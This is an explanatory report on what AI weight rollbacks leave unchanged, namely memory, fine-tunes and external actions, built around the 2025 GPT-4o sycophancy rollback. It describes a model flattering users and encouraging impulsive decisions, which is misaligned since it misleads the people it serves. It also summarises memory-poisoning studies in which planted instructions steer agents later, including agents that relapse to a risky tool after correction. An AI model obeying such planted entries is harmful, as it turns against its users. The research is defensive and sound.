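# What survives an AI weight rollback: agent memory, customer fine-tunes and changes in outside systems

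## What a weight rollback restores and what it leaves unchanged

A weight rollback replaces a deployed AI model's weights, the numbers that training produced, with those of an earlier version. Companies that run models for others (providers) do this when a new release turns out to have a fault, as OpenAI did in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The provider still has the old weights, so it needs no new training. But a rollback changes only the weights. It leaves in place any notes the faulty version saved about users, any models that customers trained from that version, and any messages it sent or changes it made to files in other companies' systems.

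### The parts of a deployed system

Weights determine how a model turns input into output. A model version is one fixed set of weights that a provider deploys under a name or date. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) reviewed 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and concluded that both terms lack clear, consistent definitions. They define a model as trained parameters plus architecture (the layout of computations that use those parameters), and a system as the model plus other components, including an interface that handles inputs and outputs. By these definitions, a weight rollback changes the model but not the rest of the system.

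The rest includes the system prompt, which *SIA* (2026), a paper on self-improving agents, defines as "fixed text prepended to every model call". A provider uses it to set tone, rules and available tools, and can edit it without retraining the model. A company that builds a product on the model often adds its own instructions.

A memory store is text or data saved outside the weights and fed back to the model in later sessions. Such stores exist because a model by itself keeps nothing between calls. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls it a "stateless inference engine". The store may hold whole transcripts, searchable pieces of them, facts in a fixed format, or short notes a model wrote about earlier conversations.

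Customers can also train a base model further on their own data, producing a fine-tune. Full fine-tuning yields a complete new set of weights. Another method, which needs less compute, trains an adapter, a small set of weights added to the unchanged base model. The broader term "derived model" covers any model made from another by fine-tuning, merging, or training on its outputs.

An agent is a model that acts through tools, such as by editing files, sending messages or making payments. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that agents plan, adapt over several steps and work with little or no human oversight. External state is whatever an agent has changed in systems that the model's provider does not own. Sun and colleagues stress that the model only produces an output describing an action, and other software carries it out. The effect is then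 stored in a mail server or a bank's ledger, so changing the model's weights cannot undo it.

### The rollback as a map

The deployment state is everything that shapes a deployed system's behaviour or records its effects. It can be written as a tuple:

D = (θ, p, M, F, E)

Here θ stands for the weights, p for the provider's instructions, M for memory, F for derived models and E for external state. Ren and colleagues describe an agent as a pair (θ, Σ), where the scaffold Σ holds prompts, memory, tools and control logic such as routing and safety constraints. The tuple used here lists memory separately and includes the provider's tool definitions and control logic in p. It also adds F and E, which are needed to describe a rollback, though not to describe a single agent.

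Let θ₀ be the earlier weights and θ′ the faulty ones. A weight rollback is then the map

(θ′, p, M, F, E) → (θ₀, p, M, F, E)

A weight rollback leaves four of the five entries unchanged, so it returns the system to its state before the faulty release only if those four are still as they were then. If the provider also edited its instructions with the release, it can restore them in a separate step.

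A reply depends on more than θ. For a user's message x, the system draws its reply from a probability distribution

P_θ(reply | p, r(x, M), x)

where r(x, M) is whatever the system retrieves from memory for that message. The rollback restores the function P and then feeds it the current contents of M. When the retrieved entries differ from those the system would have found before the release, the old weights can produce a reply they would not have given then. When the entries are the same, so is the distribution. The change therefore appears on some questions and not on others, and a short test after a rollback may miss it.

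In conversations still open when the weights are swapped, the restored model continues from a context that contains the faulty model's earlier replies. Ren and colleagues treat this working context as ephemeral, since systems typically discard it once a task ends. It therefore affects the model's output for hours, whereas a memory store can affect it for years.

The dependence on M has experimental support. *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (Goyal and Ray, 2026) held the answering model fixed and changed only which model had written its notes. The experiment used two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and 48 synthetic histories with 160 questions each. The answers were random codes that neither model could know from training. Qwen answered 47.2% of questions correctly from its own notes and 33.9% from Llama's, while Llama answered 37.6% correctly from its own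 notes and 47.5% from Qwen's. The notes contained no planted errors. In a calibration run, Llama's notes had kept 64.5% of the required evidence and Qwen's 85.6%, and a model reading the notes cannot recover evidence they omit. When the models instead stored facts under a fixed schema, switching the writer changed accuracy by at most about 0.1 percentage points.

These effect sizes can't be assumed to hold for a rollback, because the histories were artificial and the two models come from different families, while a rollback usually swaps closely related models. The structure of the test still applies, in that identical weights gave markedly different answers because another model had written the store.

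Retrieval can also go wrong. Many stores find entries with an embedding model, which turns text into lists of numbers that a search can compare. If a release also replaced the embedding model and the provider then rolled back both models, entries saved between the release and the rollback would still have numbers from the withdrawn embedding model. Goyal and Ray measured a similar mismatch during an upgrade. Re-indexing a whole store with a newer embedding model raised accuracy by 11.90 points, while re-indexing half of it raised accuracy by only 4.96. The half-converted index produced no error message because both embedding models produced lists of the same length.

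### Five days of a faulty release

Marta, an invented user, runs a small tour company. She uses a provider's assistant that has a memory and access to her email account. The assistant's new release tends to drop the exceptions when it condenses a set of rules.

| Day | Event | State at the end of the day | Differs from day zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The provider runs the old weights. | (θ₀, p, M₀, F₀, E₀) | nothing |
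| 1 | The provider deploys the faulty release. | (θ′, p, M₀, F₀, E₀) | weights |
| 2 | Marta pastes in her terms: full refund up to 14 days before departure, nothing after that. The assistant saves a note: "Customers who cancel get a full refund." | (θ′, p, M′, F₀, E₀) | weights, memory |
| 3 | She has the assistant write 300 sample answers and uses them to fine-tune the new release into an enquiry bot for her website. | (θ′, p, M′, F′, E₀) | weights, memory, derived models |
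| 4 | Mr Okafor cancels three days before his tour. The assistant emails him that he will get his €480 back. | (θ′, p, M′, F′, E′) | weights, memory, derived models, external state |
| 5 | The provider finds the fault and restores the old weights. | (θ₀, p, M′, F′, E′) | memory, derived models, external state |

On the afternoon of day 5, a second customer cancels late, and Marta asks the assistant what to answer. The old weights would have handled her full terms correctly, but the system retrieves the note instead, and the assistant advises a refund. The provider has removed the faulty weights, θ′, from its main product, but Marta's website bot still uses them to answer customers, with an adapter trained on answers that repeat the mistake.

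The damage can also spread after the rollback if the restored model bases new notes on faulty old ones. For example, the assistant might save "refunded the second customer in full, as per policy". The good weights produced this note, and its date is after the repair, so a clean-up that deletes everything the faulty version wrote would miss it. Provenance, a record of where a stored item came from and which model version wrote it, helps here only if it also lists the older notes the model used to write the new one.

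Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by acting and receiving rewards, has a much stronger operation of this kind, the environment reset. In the standard episodic setting, as *Leave no Trace* (2017) describes it, each training episode begins in a state drawn from a fixed starting distribution. This means resetting the whole environment, including the learner's position in it. That takes no effort in a simulator, but with a robot, someone has to put the objects back by hand or write a routine that does. *Intelligent Switching for Reset-Free RL* (2024) notes that the episodic setting assumes such resets every few hundred or thousand steps. If π is the learner's policy (its rule for choosing actions) and s is the state of everything else, a reset takes (π, s) to (π, s₀), where s₀ is a starting state. A weight rollback instead takes (π′, s) to (π₀, s), replacing the faulty policy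 π′ with the old policy π₀ but leaving the surroundings as the faulty one left them. That is closer to the reset-free setting of *Provable Reset-free Reinforcement Learning by No-Regret Reduction* (2023), where an episode without a reset starts from the last state of the previous one. *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning* (2021) goes further and draws the starting state only once, at the beginning of training. A deployed assistant is in much the same position, since nobody can return Marta's customers to the state they were in on Monday morning.

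### Information and the world

Some of what remains after a rollback is harder to undo than the rest. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) divides an agent's state into two parts. The first is the agent's information, which includes its context, beliefs and accumulated observations. Because this is data, an operator can always roll it back by truncating the context to an earlier point. The second is the state of the world as the agent's actions have changed it, which can be only partly reversed, depending on the action. An operator can delete a file the agent created but can't unsend an email, so the best Marta can do is write to Mr Okafor again. The paper argues that these limits are properties of the available actions, so a better planner or model does not reduce them, and by the same reasoning, restoring older weights does not either.

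Their division concerns a single run, and "always" needs a qualification when an agent has stored memory. Truncating a context does not delete a note that the agent has already saved to a store, so an operator needs a second mechanism for that. *ChronoMem* (Su, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) provides one. It saves a snapshot of the whole memory at every write and keeps a pointer to the active snapshot. A rollback moves the pointer back, and every later read returns only the older contents. In the notation above, this takes M′ to M₀ and leaves θ, p, F′ and E′ unchanged, which makes it roughly the complement of a weight rollback. Correct notes from the same days disappear along with the bad one. Su and colleagues state that they do not try to undo side effects in third-party services. They add that the session rewind in Google's Agent Development Kit, on which they built, also leaves external dependencies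 and any user-level or application-level state unchanged.

Notes about users are only part of what persists. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Always-On Agents*, survey agents whose behaviour depends on state from earlier sessions, and their list runs well past memory in the ordinary sense:

- task ledgers, which record open jobs, deadlines and half-finished operations
- permissions and consents
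- records of where stored items came from and who changed them
- memory shared between several users or agents
- triggers, the conditions under which an agent acts without a prompt
- credentials, such as the tokens that open an account at another company
- external commitments, such as payments, messages and database entries

In the tuple, ledgers, permissions, records, shared memory and triggers all fall under M because they are saved data that later sessions act on. External commitments fall under E. Credentials involve both, since the agent's copy of a token is in M but the access it grants is in someone else's system, so deleting the copy does not revoke the access. Triggers may be the easiest to overlook. If the faulty release had scheduled a weekly refund run for Marta, the schedule would start the restored model every week without anyone prompting it.

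Ding and colleagues classified 435 works by the operations they cover. Of these, 269 covered retrieving state and 200 covered writing it, but only 27 exposed any rollback mechanism. The researchers call the collection a scoped map, not a census, so the proportions are rough, but the imbalance is large enough to be meaningful anyway.

### Who can reset what

Whoever holds a component decides whether to reset it. The provider of a hosted model holds the weights, θ, and can replace them for everyone in one operation. The provider of an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, can only publish a different file and hope that users switch. Providers hold their own instructions, but the companies that build on their models hold theirs. Sun and colleagues cite the AlienChat dispute in China, in which a court convicted an application's developers of producing obscene material. The court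 blamed the developers rather than the underlying model, because components of their system had elicited the behaviour. A rollback by the model's provider would have left those components unchanged.

Either the provider or the customer may store an agent's memory. Anthropic's *Versions de mémoire*, a page of its developer documentation, describes a store on the provider's side. Every change to a memory adds a version that records who made the change, and the versions remain for a retention period even after someone deletes the memory. A provider with such a history can find and reverse particular writes. If the customer keeps the notes in a private database, only the customer can look for them. In either case, the provider may not be able to tell which notes are wrong. For example, someone who has not read Marta's terms could not tell from the sentence "Customers who cancel get a full refund"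 that it is an error.

The provider and the customer often both have a stake in a derived model. The provider may run Marta's enquiry bot on its own machines, but she chose the training data, and withdrawing the bot would break part of her website. If she had downloaded the weights, the provider could not withdraw it.

External state belongs to the customer or to third parties. Marta can correct files on her own computers, but the email is in Mr Okafor's inbox. If he has already booked another holiday because of it, that booking is with a company that has never dealt with the provider.

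## The GPT-4o rollback of April 2025 and ChatGPT's memory

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT sycophantic, so that it flattered users and agreed with them when it should have corrected them. The company restored the previous version within a week. ChatGPT could already carry information from one conversation into the next. On 10 April, two weeks before the update, OpenAI had extended this to a user's whole chat history, according to a thread on its community forum, *ChatGPT can now reference all past conversations* (2025). The sycophantic version therefore ran in a product that kept much of what it and its users said to each other.

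### From release to rollback

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, is the company's second and more detailed account of the episode. The rollout of the update began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Staff watched usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday they could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night they edited the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday 28 April they began restoring the previous GPT-4o version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable.

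OpenAI restored the old version for free users first, overnight. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, then said paying users would get it later on Tuesday 29 April, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025). Some paying users could therefore have talked to the faulty version on six calendar days.

OpenAI changed the system prompt (p) on Sunday and began changing the weights (θ) on Monday. It does not say whether it withdrew the prompt edits once the old weights were back. The programmer Simon Willison describes the edits as a temporary fix in a commentary also titled *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (Willison, 2025). Changing the prompt alone might not have been enough. The Decoder quotes Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, who argued that once fine-tuning has made a model sycophantic, the tendency is in its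 weights and instructions cannot simply switch it off.

OpenAI attributes the fault to several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One was a new reward signal, a score used in reinforcement learning, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Independent research gives some support to the idea that ratings favour agreement. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined 12,759 votes between pairs of responses on Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models. Users preferred the more agreeable response in 28.4% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 19.8%. When the user had made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, the gap widened to 23.4 percentage points.

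The Decoder reported at the time of release that the update also changed when and how GPT-4o saves memories. ChatGPT may therefore have saved different things about its users during the few days the update was live than it had before.

### What the account leaves out

In its account of the rollback, OpenAI says that GPT-4o traffic is using the previous version again. It does not mention memories saved during the faulty release, chats from those days, or advice that users had already followed. OpenAI may have corrected the memories without saying so, but it gives no sign that it looked for affected entries or told users to check theirs.

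If a user resumed a 26 April conversation on 30 April, its context still contained the faulty version's praise. If the "reference chat history" setting was on, that conversation could also influence new ones.

The effects of ChatGPT's advice are harder to trace. OpenAI writes that the update could encourage impulsive actions and reinforce negative emotions, and that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. If someone resigned from a job or ended a friendship because of such a conversation, the result is external state, and OpenAI would learn of it only if the user mentioned it.

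Other companies' products may also hold some of the output. The Decoder notes that developers could call the newest ChatGPT model under the name "chatgpt-4o-latest". An application that did so would have followed ChatGPT's updates automatically, and any output it saved would be in its developer's database. A change to ChatGPT's weights does not alter customers' own fine-tunes of GPT-4o, because they are separate models.

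### How ChatGPT remembers

In April 2025, ChatGPT's memory had two parts, each with its own setting. OpenAI describes both in *How does “Reference saved memories” work?*. Saved memories are discrete details, such as a name or a dietary preference. Reference to chat history lets ChatGPT use information from past conversations that the user did not ask it to save. For example, a user who once mentioned liking Thai food might get a Thai suggestion when asking about lunch.

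Users create some of the saved entries, and the system adds others when it classes a detail as useful. Ding and colleagues cite an audit of 2,050 real entries in assistants' persistent memory, which found that the assistants had created 96% of them without the user's authorization. If ChatGPT's saved entries were similar in April 2025, most people with an entry from the faulty release would not have known it was there.

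ChatGPT's memory is now broader. OpenAI's current help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*, distinguishes a legacy list of individual memories from "improved memory", a summary that the system keeps updating. Users can switch between the two versions where OpenAI offers both. Depending on plan and region, the system can draw on past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, stored files and connected apps such as Gmail.

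Products differ in how much stored text they add to the prompt. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites system prompts that people have extracted from commercial assistants, which suggest that these products usually insert a fixed set of memories at the start of every conversation. By contrast, OpenAI says that ChatGPT currently looks for relevant context when this is likely to improve a response.

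This difference affects how many answers one bad entry can influence. If the system inserts every entry, the retrieved material r(x, M) is the same for every message x, so a bad entry is included even with unrelated questions. With selective retrieval, the entry is included only when a message resembles it, so it influences fewer answers but is harder to notice.

### Why deleting a chat does not delete a memory

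A saved memory is a separate copy of something from a chat. When OpenAI announced the memory feature, it wrote that memories "aren't linked to specific conversations". Deleting either the chat or the memory leaves the other in place, so a user must delete both to remove the information. The table lists what each operation on the current help page removes, with a weight rollback added for comparison.

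| Operation | Saved memory | Information drawn from past chats | The chat itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| User deletes the chat | stays | loses its source, but the update can take time | goes |
| User deletes the saved memory | goes, though OpenAI may keep a log for up to 30 days | can stay | stays |
| User turns off "Reference chat history" | stays | OpenAI schedules it for deletion within 30 days | stays |
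| User selects "Delete and turn off memory" | goes if the memory summary shows it | goes if the memory summary shows it | stays |
| Provider restores older weights | stays | stays | stays |

Suppose that on 26 April a user, Daniel, tells ChatGPT that he wants to leave his job and put his savings into a food truck. The faulty version calls the plan brilliant and saves a note: "User is leaving his job to start a food truck and has excellent business instincts." In June he asks the restored model whether to sign a two-year lease on a kitchen, and the system adds the note to the prompt. Deleting the April chat would not remove the note, and if Daniel deleted only the note, the system could draw the same idea from the chat again. For this reason OpenAI tells users who want to remove a memory to delete both, and to check stored files and connected apps. Daniel might prefer to edit the note, because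 its first half is true.

Another control, "Don't mention this again", makes future references less likely but deletes nothing. Turning memory off and later back on may bring information back, because the system can create new memories from chats still in the history. Temporary chats never create or update memories. At launch, OpenAI said they would not use memory at all, but they can now use existing memories if the user chooses.

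A user who wants to clean up after a faulty release can therefore delete entries but has little help finding them. ChatGPT can list sources below a response, such as a past chat or a saved memory, but OpenAI warns that the list may be incomplete. The help page mentions version history for saved memories on some plans, but not a label showing which model version wrote an entry. In a table of publicly documented memory controls, Ding and colleagues list tools for viewing, editing and deleting ChatGPT memories. They find weaker public documentation of where derived information came from and how a deletion spreads across memory, chats, files and apps. Their table also covers products such as Microsoft's Copilot and Anthropic's Claude Code, and they conclude that public controls usually stop at editing or disabling memory.

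The continually updated summary creates the same problem for OpenAI as Marta's second refund note. If the system rewrites text in June from an April chat, the new text has a June date, so a search by date would miss it. Repairing such a memory store is a separate research problem.

### Does memory make a model more agreeable?

OpenAI wrote that user memory made the effects of sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence that memory increased sycophancy broadly. It published no data on either point. Willison, who had long been suspicious of the memory feature, took the statement to mean that memory might have played a part but was not definitively the cause.

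*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) is the study closest to ordinary use. For two weeks, 38 students at US colleges asked a chatbot running GPT 4.1 Mini their everyday questions, an average of 90 each. The researchers condensed each person's conversations into a memory profile, then gave the profiles to five models along with ten requests for personal advice, adapted from Reddit posts whose readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. An answer counted as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

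Without any context, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave such answers 30% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4 36% and GPT 4.1 Mini 73%. With memory profiles, these rates were 45, 33 and 16 percentage points higher, respectively. GPT 5.1 and Llama 4 Scout showed no significant change with profiles.

The increases were much smaller, at 12, 2 and 4 points, when the first three models received the full conversations, which contain more information about the user than a profile. Jain and colleagues suggest that the instruction to personalize, which came with the profile, may matter more than the user's history. If so, a provider could reduce the effect by editing its instructions, without changing users' memories.

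Bhattacharjee and colleagues used far more questions, but their users were fictional. They wrote 3,298 messages designed to tempt a model into unwarranted agreement and tested 14 models, including GPT-4o. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of a different person changed little, so the increase depended on the profile's content. When 32,000 tokens (word fragments) of unrelated science and coding questions separated the profile from the message, the increase shrank to 2.42 points.

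These results fit OpenAI's first claim and count somewhat against the second, since the increase appeared in all 14 models. They do not refute the second claim, because the experiment used synthetic profiles in what Bhattacharjee and colleagues call a stress test, and real memories may be sparser and less relevant.

Errors are more frequent when the stored material is misleading. In *MemSyco-Bench*, Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked three models factual questions with and without a remembered remark that pointed to a wrong answer. DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed the most, with accuracy falling from 56.1% to 40.2%. The share of its answers that followed the misleading cue rose from 24.3% to 52.3%.

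Pulipaka and colleagues report the highest rates, including 88% for GPT-4o and 59% for GPT-5.2 on 200 sycophancy tests. But they used a search procedure to find combinations of memories and questions that provoke failure, and they counted a model as failing if any of three attempts went wrong. The rates therefore show how badly memory can mislead a model in hard cases and are a poor guide to an average conversation. Across the models in that test, retrieving only memories very similar to the question cut sycophancy failures from 88% to 14%, but failures on questions that needed a memory rose from 20% to 97%.

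All these experiments compare a model that has stored context with one that does not. The rollback raises a narrower question, because many ChatGPT users had memories before 24 April. Let S(θ, M) be the rate of inappropriate agreement for weights θ and memory M. The experiments estimate

S(θ, M) − S(θ, ∅)

where ∅ is an empty store. What the faulty release left behind is

S(θ₀, M′) − S(θ₀, M₀)

that is, the old weights with the memory after the release, minus the old weights with the memory as it would have been without it. The second difference could be close to zero even if the first is large, for instance if the faulty version saved the same facts about Daniel as the old one would have.

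One experiment comes close to measuring it. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) generated conversations in which a user states a misconception, passed them through three commercial memory systems, and then asked the model a related question. The assistant supported the user's mistake in one version of the conversations, much as the faulty GPT-4o might have, and pushed back in another.

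On moral questions, with Zep as the memory system, the model later adopted the user's error in 24.8% of cases when the assistant had been supportive and 15.7% when it had been critical. The rates were 43.7% and 31.0% with MemOS, and 43.7% and 42.1% with Mem0. Whether an assistant's flattery affects later conversations thus depends on what the memory system extracts. Zep appears to keep some of the assistant's stance, while Mem0 keeps the user's claim almost regardless of the assistant's reply.

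In general, much of the error came from the extraction step. GPT-5.2 adopted the user's error on 5.7% of moral questions when it had the whole chat history, and on 41.2% when it had only Mem0's extracts. On science questions the rates were 1.1% and 3.5%. Bensal and colleagues explain that the extracts tend to keep what the user believed and drop the correction. The extracts did preserve a user's own change of mind, however. When the user had accepted the assistant's criticism, the rate with Mem0 fell from 42.1% to 6.9%. A sycophantic release gives users fewer occasions to change their minds, so it could leave uncorrected beliefs in memory even when the memory system ignores the assistant's praise.

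The experiment used synthetic conversations and did not test ChatGPT's own memory system. The differences of 9 points for Zep and 13 for MemOS show that a faulty assistant can leave a measurable trace in memory, but they do not measure how much GPT-4o affected ChatGPT's memory.

### What a small test release limits

Before the full release, OpenAI ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their behaviour with that of other users. Such a test limits how many people use a faulty version, and therefore how many memory stores it can write to.

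OpenAI gives no size for the test group, and neither its account nor its help page has a count of ChatGPT users or of those with memory enabled. The following numbers are invented for illustration. Let N be the number of users with memory on, s the share of them in the test, and w the share of stores that gain at least one flawed entry when their owner uses the faulty version. Let c be the chance that the test reveals the fault and stops the release. If each store counts once, the expected number with a flawed entry is

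N · w · [s + (1 − c)(1 − s)]

With 100 million users, a 1% test group and flawed entries in 5% of stores, this gives:

| Chance that the test reveals the fault | Expected stores with a flawed entry |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5,000,000 |
| 50% | 2,525,000 |
| 90% | 545,000 |
| 100% | 50,000 |

Using a smaller test group hardly helps unless the test reliably catches the fault. If the test has a 90% chance of catching it, halving the group lowers the expected number only from 545,000 to 522,500. Keeping the original group and raising the chance to 95% lowers the expected number to 297,500.

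OpenAI released the April 2025 GPT-4o update after test users seemed to like it, based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. A flattering model can do well on all of these measures, so a larger test would probably have made the company more confident in the wrong conclusion. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy in its release process and went ahead. It has since promised to add one, along with an optional "alpha" phase in which volunteers give direct feedback.

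Even a test that works can leave flawed entries to clean up. In the example, 50,000 stores still contain one after the provider ends the test and returns everyone to the old weights. OpenAI's A/B test came before the rollout, so the new version could have written to some users' memories before 24 April. Any search for those entries would have to start from the test period and would require a record of who was in the test and when.

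A provider could avoid this by blocking memory writes for test users, as ChatGPT already does in temporary chats. But the April update also changed how GPT-4o saves memories, and a test without writes could not have shown whether that change worked. The provider could instead let test users' chats write to a separate copy of their memory, and discard the copy if it withdraws the release. Discarding it would also erase any correct information users had given ChatGPT during the test.

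## Experiments on repairing an agent's corrupted memory

Repairing a memory store after a faulty release requires removing the bad entries and anything the system later wrote from them. ChatGPT's controls let a user delete single entries, which covers only the first part. Most of the evidence on how a bad entry affects later sessions comes from security research, where experimenters plant one in an agent's memory and track its effects. Fewer studies test whether memory systems can correct everything that depended on a fact when that fact changes.

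### The life of a memory entry

Memory software for agents generally works in a loop. *Forget the Lineage* (2026), a paper on erasing agent memory, describes this loop for mem0 and similar products. When new messages arrive, the software searches its store for related entries and passes them to a language model with the messages. The model writes new entries, such as extracted facts, updates to older facts or session summaries. The software then adds an embedding of each entry to its search index. Later searches return these entries, and the model uses them to write more. In a test on LoCoMo, a benchmark of long conversations, 2,795 turns led to 967 model-written entries.

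The table takes the note that Marta's assistant saved about her tour company, "Customers who cancel get a full refund", through this loop.

| Step | What happens | What remains if Marta deletes only the note |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | The faulty model condenses her terms into one sentence. | the chat in which it did so |
| Summarizing or merging | The model repeats the rule in a summary of her business. | the summary |
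| Indexing | The software stores embeddings of the note and the summary. | the summary's embedding, and sometimes the note's own |
| Retrieval | The system adds the note to the prompt of a new conversation. | the assistant's reply in that conversation |
| Action | The assistant promises a customer a refund and saves a record of it. | the email and the record |

The summary and the refund record can affect later answers because a search can return them. Some other leftovers cannot be returned by a search. *Forget the Lineage* lists deleted rows in free database pages, old vectors in index files, and backups, and reports that version 2.2.1 of mem0 copies the text of a deleted memory into a history table. These copies are a privacy problem, but they change the assistant's behaviour only if someone restores them.

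*More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) puts the limit of a simple deletion in set notation. Let D⁻ be the entries derived from a note before the deletion, and R the entries that the deletion removes. The derived entries that remain are then

D⁺ = D⁻ \ R

If R contains only the note, D⁺ equals D⁻ and every derived entry stays. Later maintenance may still remove some of these entries, and searches may never return others.

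Ding and colleagues explain that some systems lower an old entry's rank as it ages instead of deleting it, so the right question can still bring it back. Summarizing often discards the record of sources, so nobody can tell from the store which summaries repeat a bad note.

### How long a bad entry keeps its effect

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) tracked planted instructions in five open-source memory systems. An agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna worked through a series of office, travel, banking or messaging tasks, starting each in a new session with only the retrieved memories added to the request. The researchers put an extra instruction in one tool result in the first session and never repeated it. They then measured how often the memory system retrieved the instruction in later sessions and how often the agent carried it out.

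They also compared snapshots of the store, which let them distinguish entries from the first session from later copies. The table covers 93 runs, each limited to one type of task and using instructions that the researchers had not tuned to a particular memory system.

| Memory system | Later sessions that retrieved the instruction | Share of those that retrieved a later copy | Later sessions in which the agent carried it out |
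|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 90% | 40% | 21% |
| Memora | 86% | 38% | 20% |
| Letta | 65% | 23% | 15% |
| Mem0 | 57% | 22% | 8% |
| Graphiti | 33% | 18% | 8% |

The test software left retrieved memories out of the text it saved after each session, so the later copies came from the agent's own messages and actions, much as Marta's assistant recorded a refund it had granted because of the bad note.

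Yang and colleagues did not test deletion, but deleting only the original entries at the end of these runs would have left the copies in the store. The search had already returned at least one copy in 18% to 40% of the affected sessions. That share could rise after a deletion, because a copy that used to rank below the original might take its place in the search results.

Other entries in the store can also make a bad entry less likely to take effect. In longer runs that mixed the four types of task, the agent followed the instruction less often as sessions passed, except with Letta, which keeps part of its memory permanently in the prompt. The researchers then repeated the mixed runs with stores that already held about 50 ordinary conversations. Letta's retrieval rate fell from 55.7% to 7.9%, and its agent never carried out the instruction. With Memora, the agent still carried it out in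 5.3% of later sessions, and at least once in 45% of runs. One bad entry may therefore do more harm in a new user's store than in one that has grown for years.

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, tested assistants from several vendors. In 41.0% to 73.9% of evaluations, the assistant saved a planted memory that then changed its behaviour in a later conversation.

Telling an agent that it is wrong may not help while the corrupted entry remains in its memory. In *From Storage to Steering*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave agents a safe and a risky version of the same tool and stored a preference for the risky one in some agents' memory. Only agents with that entry chose the risky tool. The researchers corrected these agents in words and then set further tasks, but the agents went back to the risky tool every time. This happened with GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5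 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in both LangChain and LlamaIndex, two common frameworks for building agents.

The whole test took place in one session, so the correction was still part of the conversation when the agents relapsed. A new session would normally begin without the correction, but the entry would still be in the store. In the notation used earlier, the user's correction changes the message x but not M, so the next retrieval r(x, M) can return the same entry.

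The agents had instructions to put stored preferences ahead of default guidelines, which might explain the result. Xu and colleagues removed that wording in a related test that involved no corrections, and GPT-5 mini and Claude still chose the risky tool in 94.4% of trials.

All three experiments used entries that an attacker would want an agent to obey. A faulty release mostly leaves wrong facts and lopsided summaries, which may influence a model less than a direct command but are also harder to recognize as bad. The rates from these experiments could therefore be too high or too low for a faulty release.

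### Correcting what depends on a changed fact

A correction that does reach the store must also reach the entries that relied on the old version. Jung, Rubinstein and colleagues (2026), in *MEME*, tested this with six memory systems and 100 scripted histories of about 35,000 tokens each. One small model, GPT-4.1 mini, ran the memory systems and answered the questions. Three of the benchmark's six tasks concern changes and deletions:

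- **Cascade:** A user says which medication they would switch to if they developed high blood pressure, and later reports that they have it. The system should infer the new medication. Average accuracy was 3%.
- **Absence:** A fact changes and no rule gives a new value for something that depended on it. The system should answer that this is now uncertain. Average accuracy was 1%.
- **Deletion:** A user asks the assistant to remove a fact, such as a hobby. The system should stop reporting it. Average accuracy was 17%.

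A system received credit only if it had also answered correctly before the change, so a system that had never stored the fact could not pass by accident.

Of the three, absence is the closest to a clean-up after a faulty release. If Marta deletes the refund note, nothing in the store replaces it. The agent should then treat a summary that repeats the rule as doubtful, which hardly any system managed to do.

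Jung and colleagues traced individual failures and found that most systems had stored both the dependency and the change. Graphiti, for instance, had saved a rule, the old value and the event that altered it, but its search returned only the rule and the old value. The memory systems were not the only cause of failure, because GPT-4.1 mini still scored only 3% on Cascade, 4% on Absence and 45% on Deletion when it received the entire history without one.

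Entries that a change makes invalid are harder to find the more steps they are from the change. *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (2026) measured how well systems find these entries, using an F1 score that penalizes both missed entries and false alarms. Mem0 scored 65.1 for entries one step from the change, 47.2 at two steps and 30.8 at three or more. A procedure that follows dependencies from entry to entry raised these scores to 73.4, 62.1 and 51.0. The gain was largest at three or more steps, though the benchmark has only 50 cases. *PACMI* (2026) similarly looks for entries that new evidence may affect directly, then invalidates the entries derived from them.

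### Would the restored model ignore bad entries?

A provider might not need to clean up the memory store if a model with the old weights, or better ones, is less likely to rely on bad entries. Testing this requires keeping the store fixed and changing only the model that reads it.

Jung and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1 mini with the stronger Claude Sonnet 4 as the answering model. Average accuracy on Cascade fell from 3% to 2%. On Absence, accuracy rose from 0% to 12% for one of the two systems that search unedited pieces of the conversation, and from 0% to 16% for the other. The stronger model made little difference overall, largely because many searches didn't return the evidence it needed.

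Specific instructions helped more. When the researchers told the answering model to identify the rule, check whether its source had changed and only then answer, one of the search systems reached 34% on Cascade and 41% on Absence. But the same prompt lowered that system's accuracy at repeating a stored fact word for word from 95% to 55%. Jung and colleagues treat the prompt as a diagnostic rather than a remedy because it gives the model the method for solving exactly the questions in the test.

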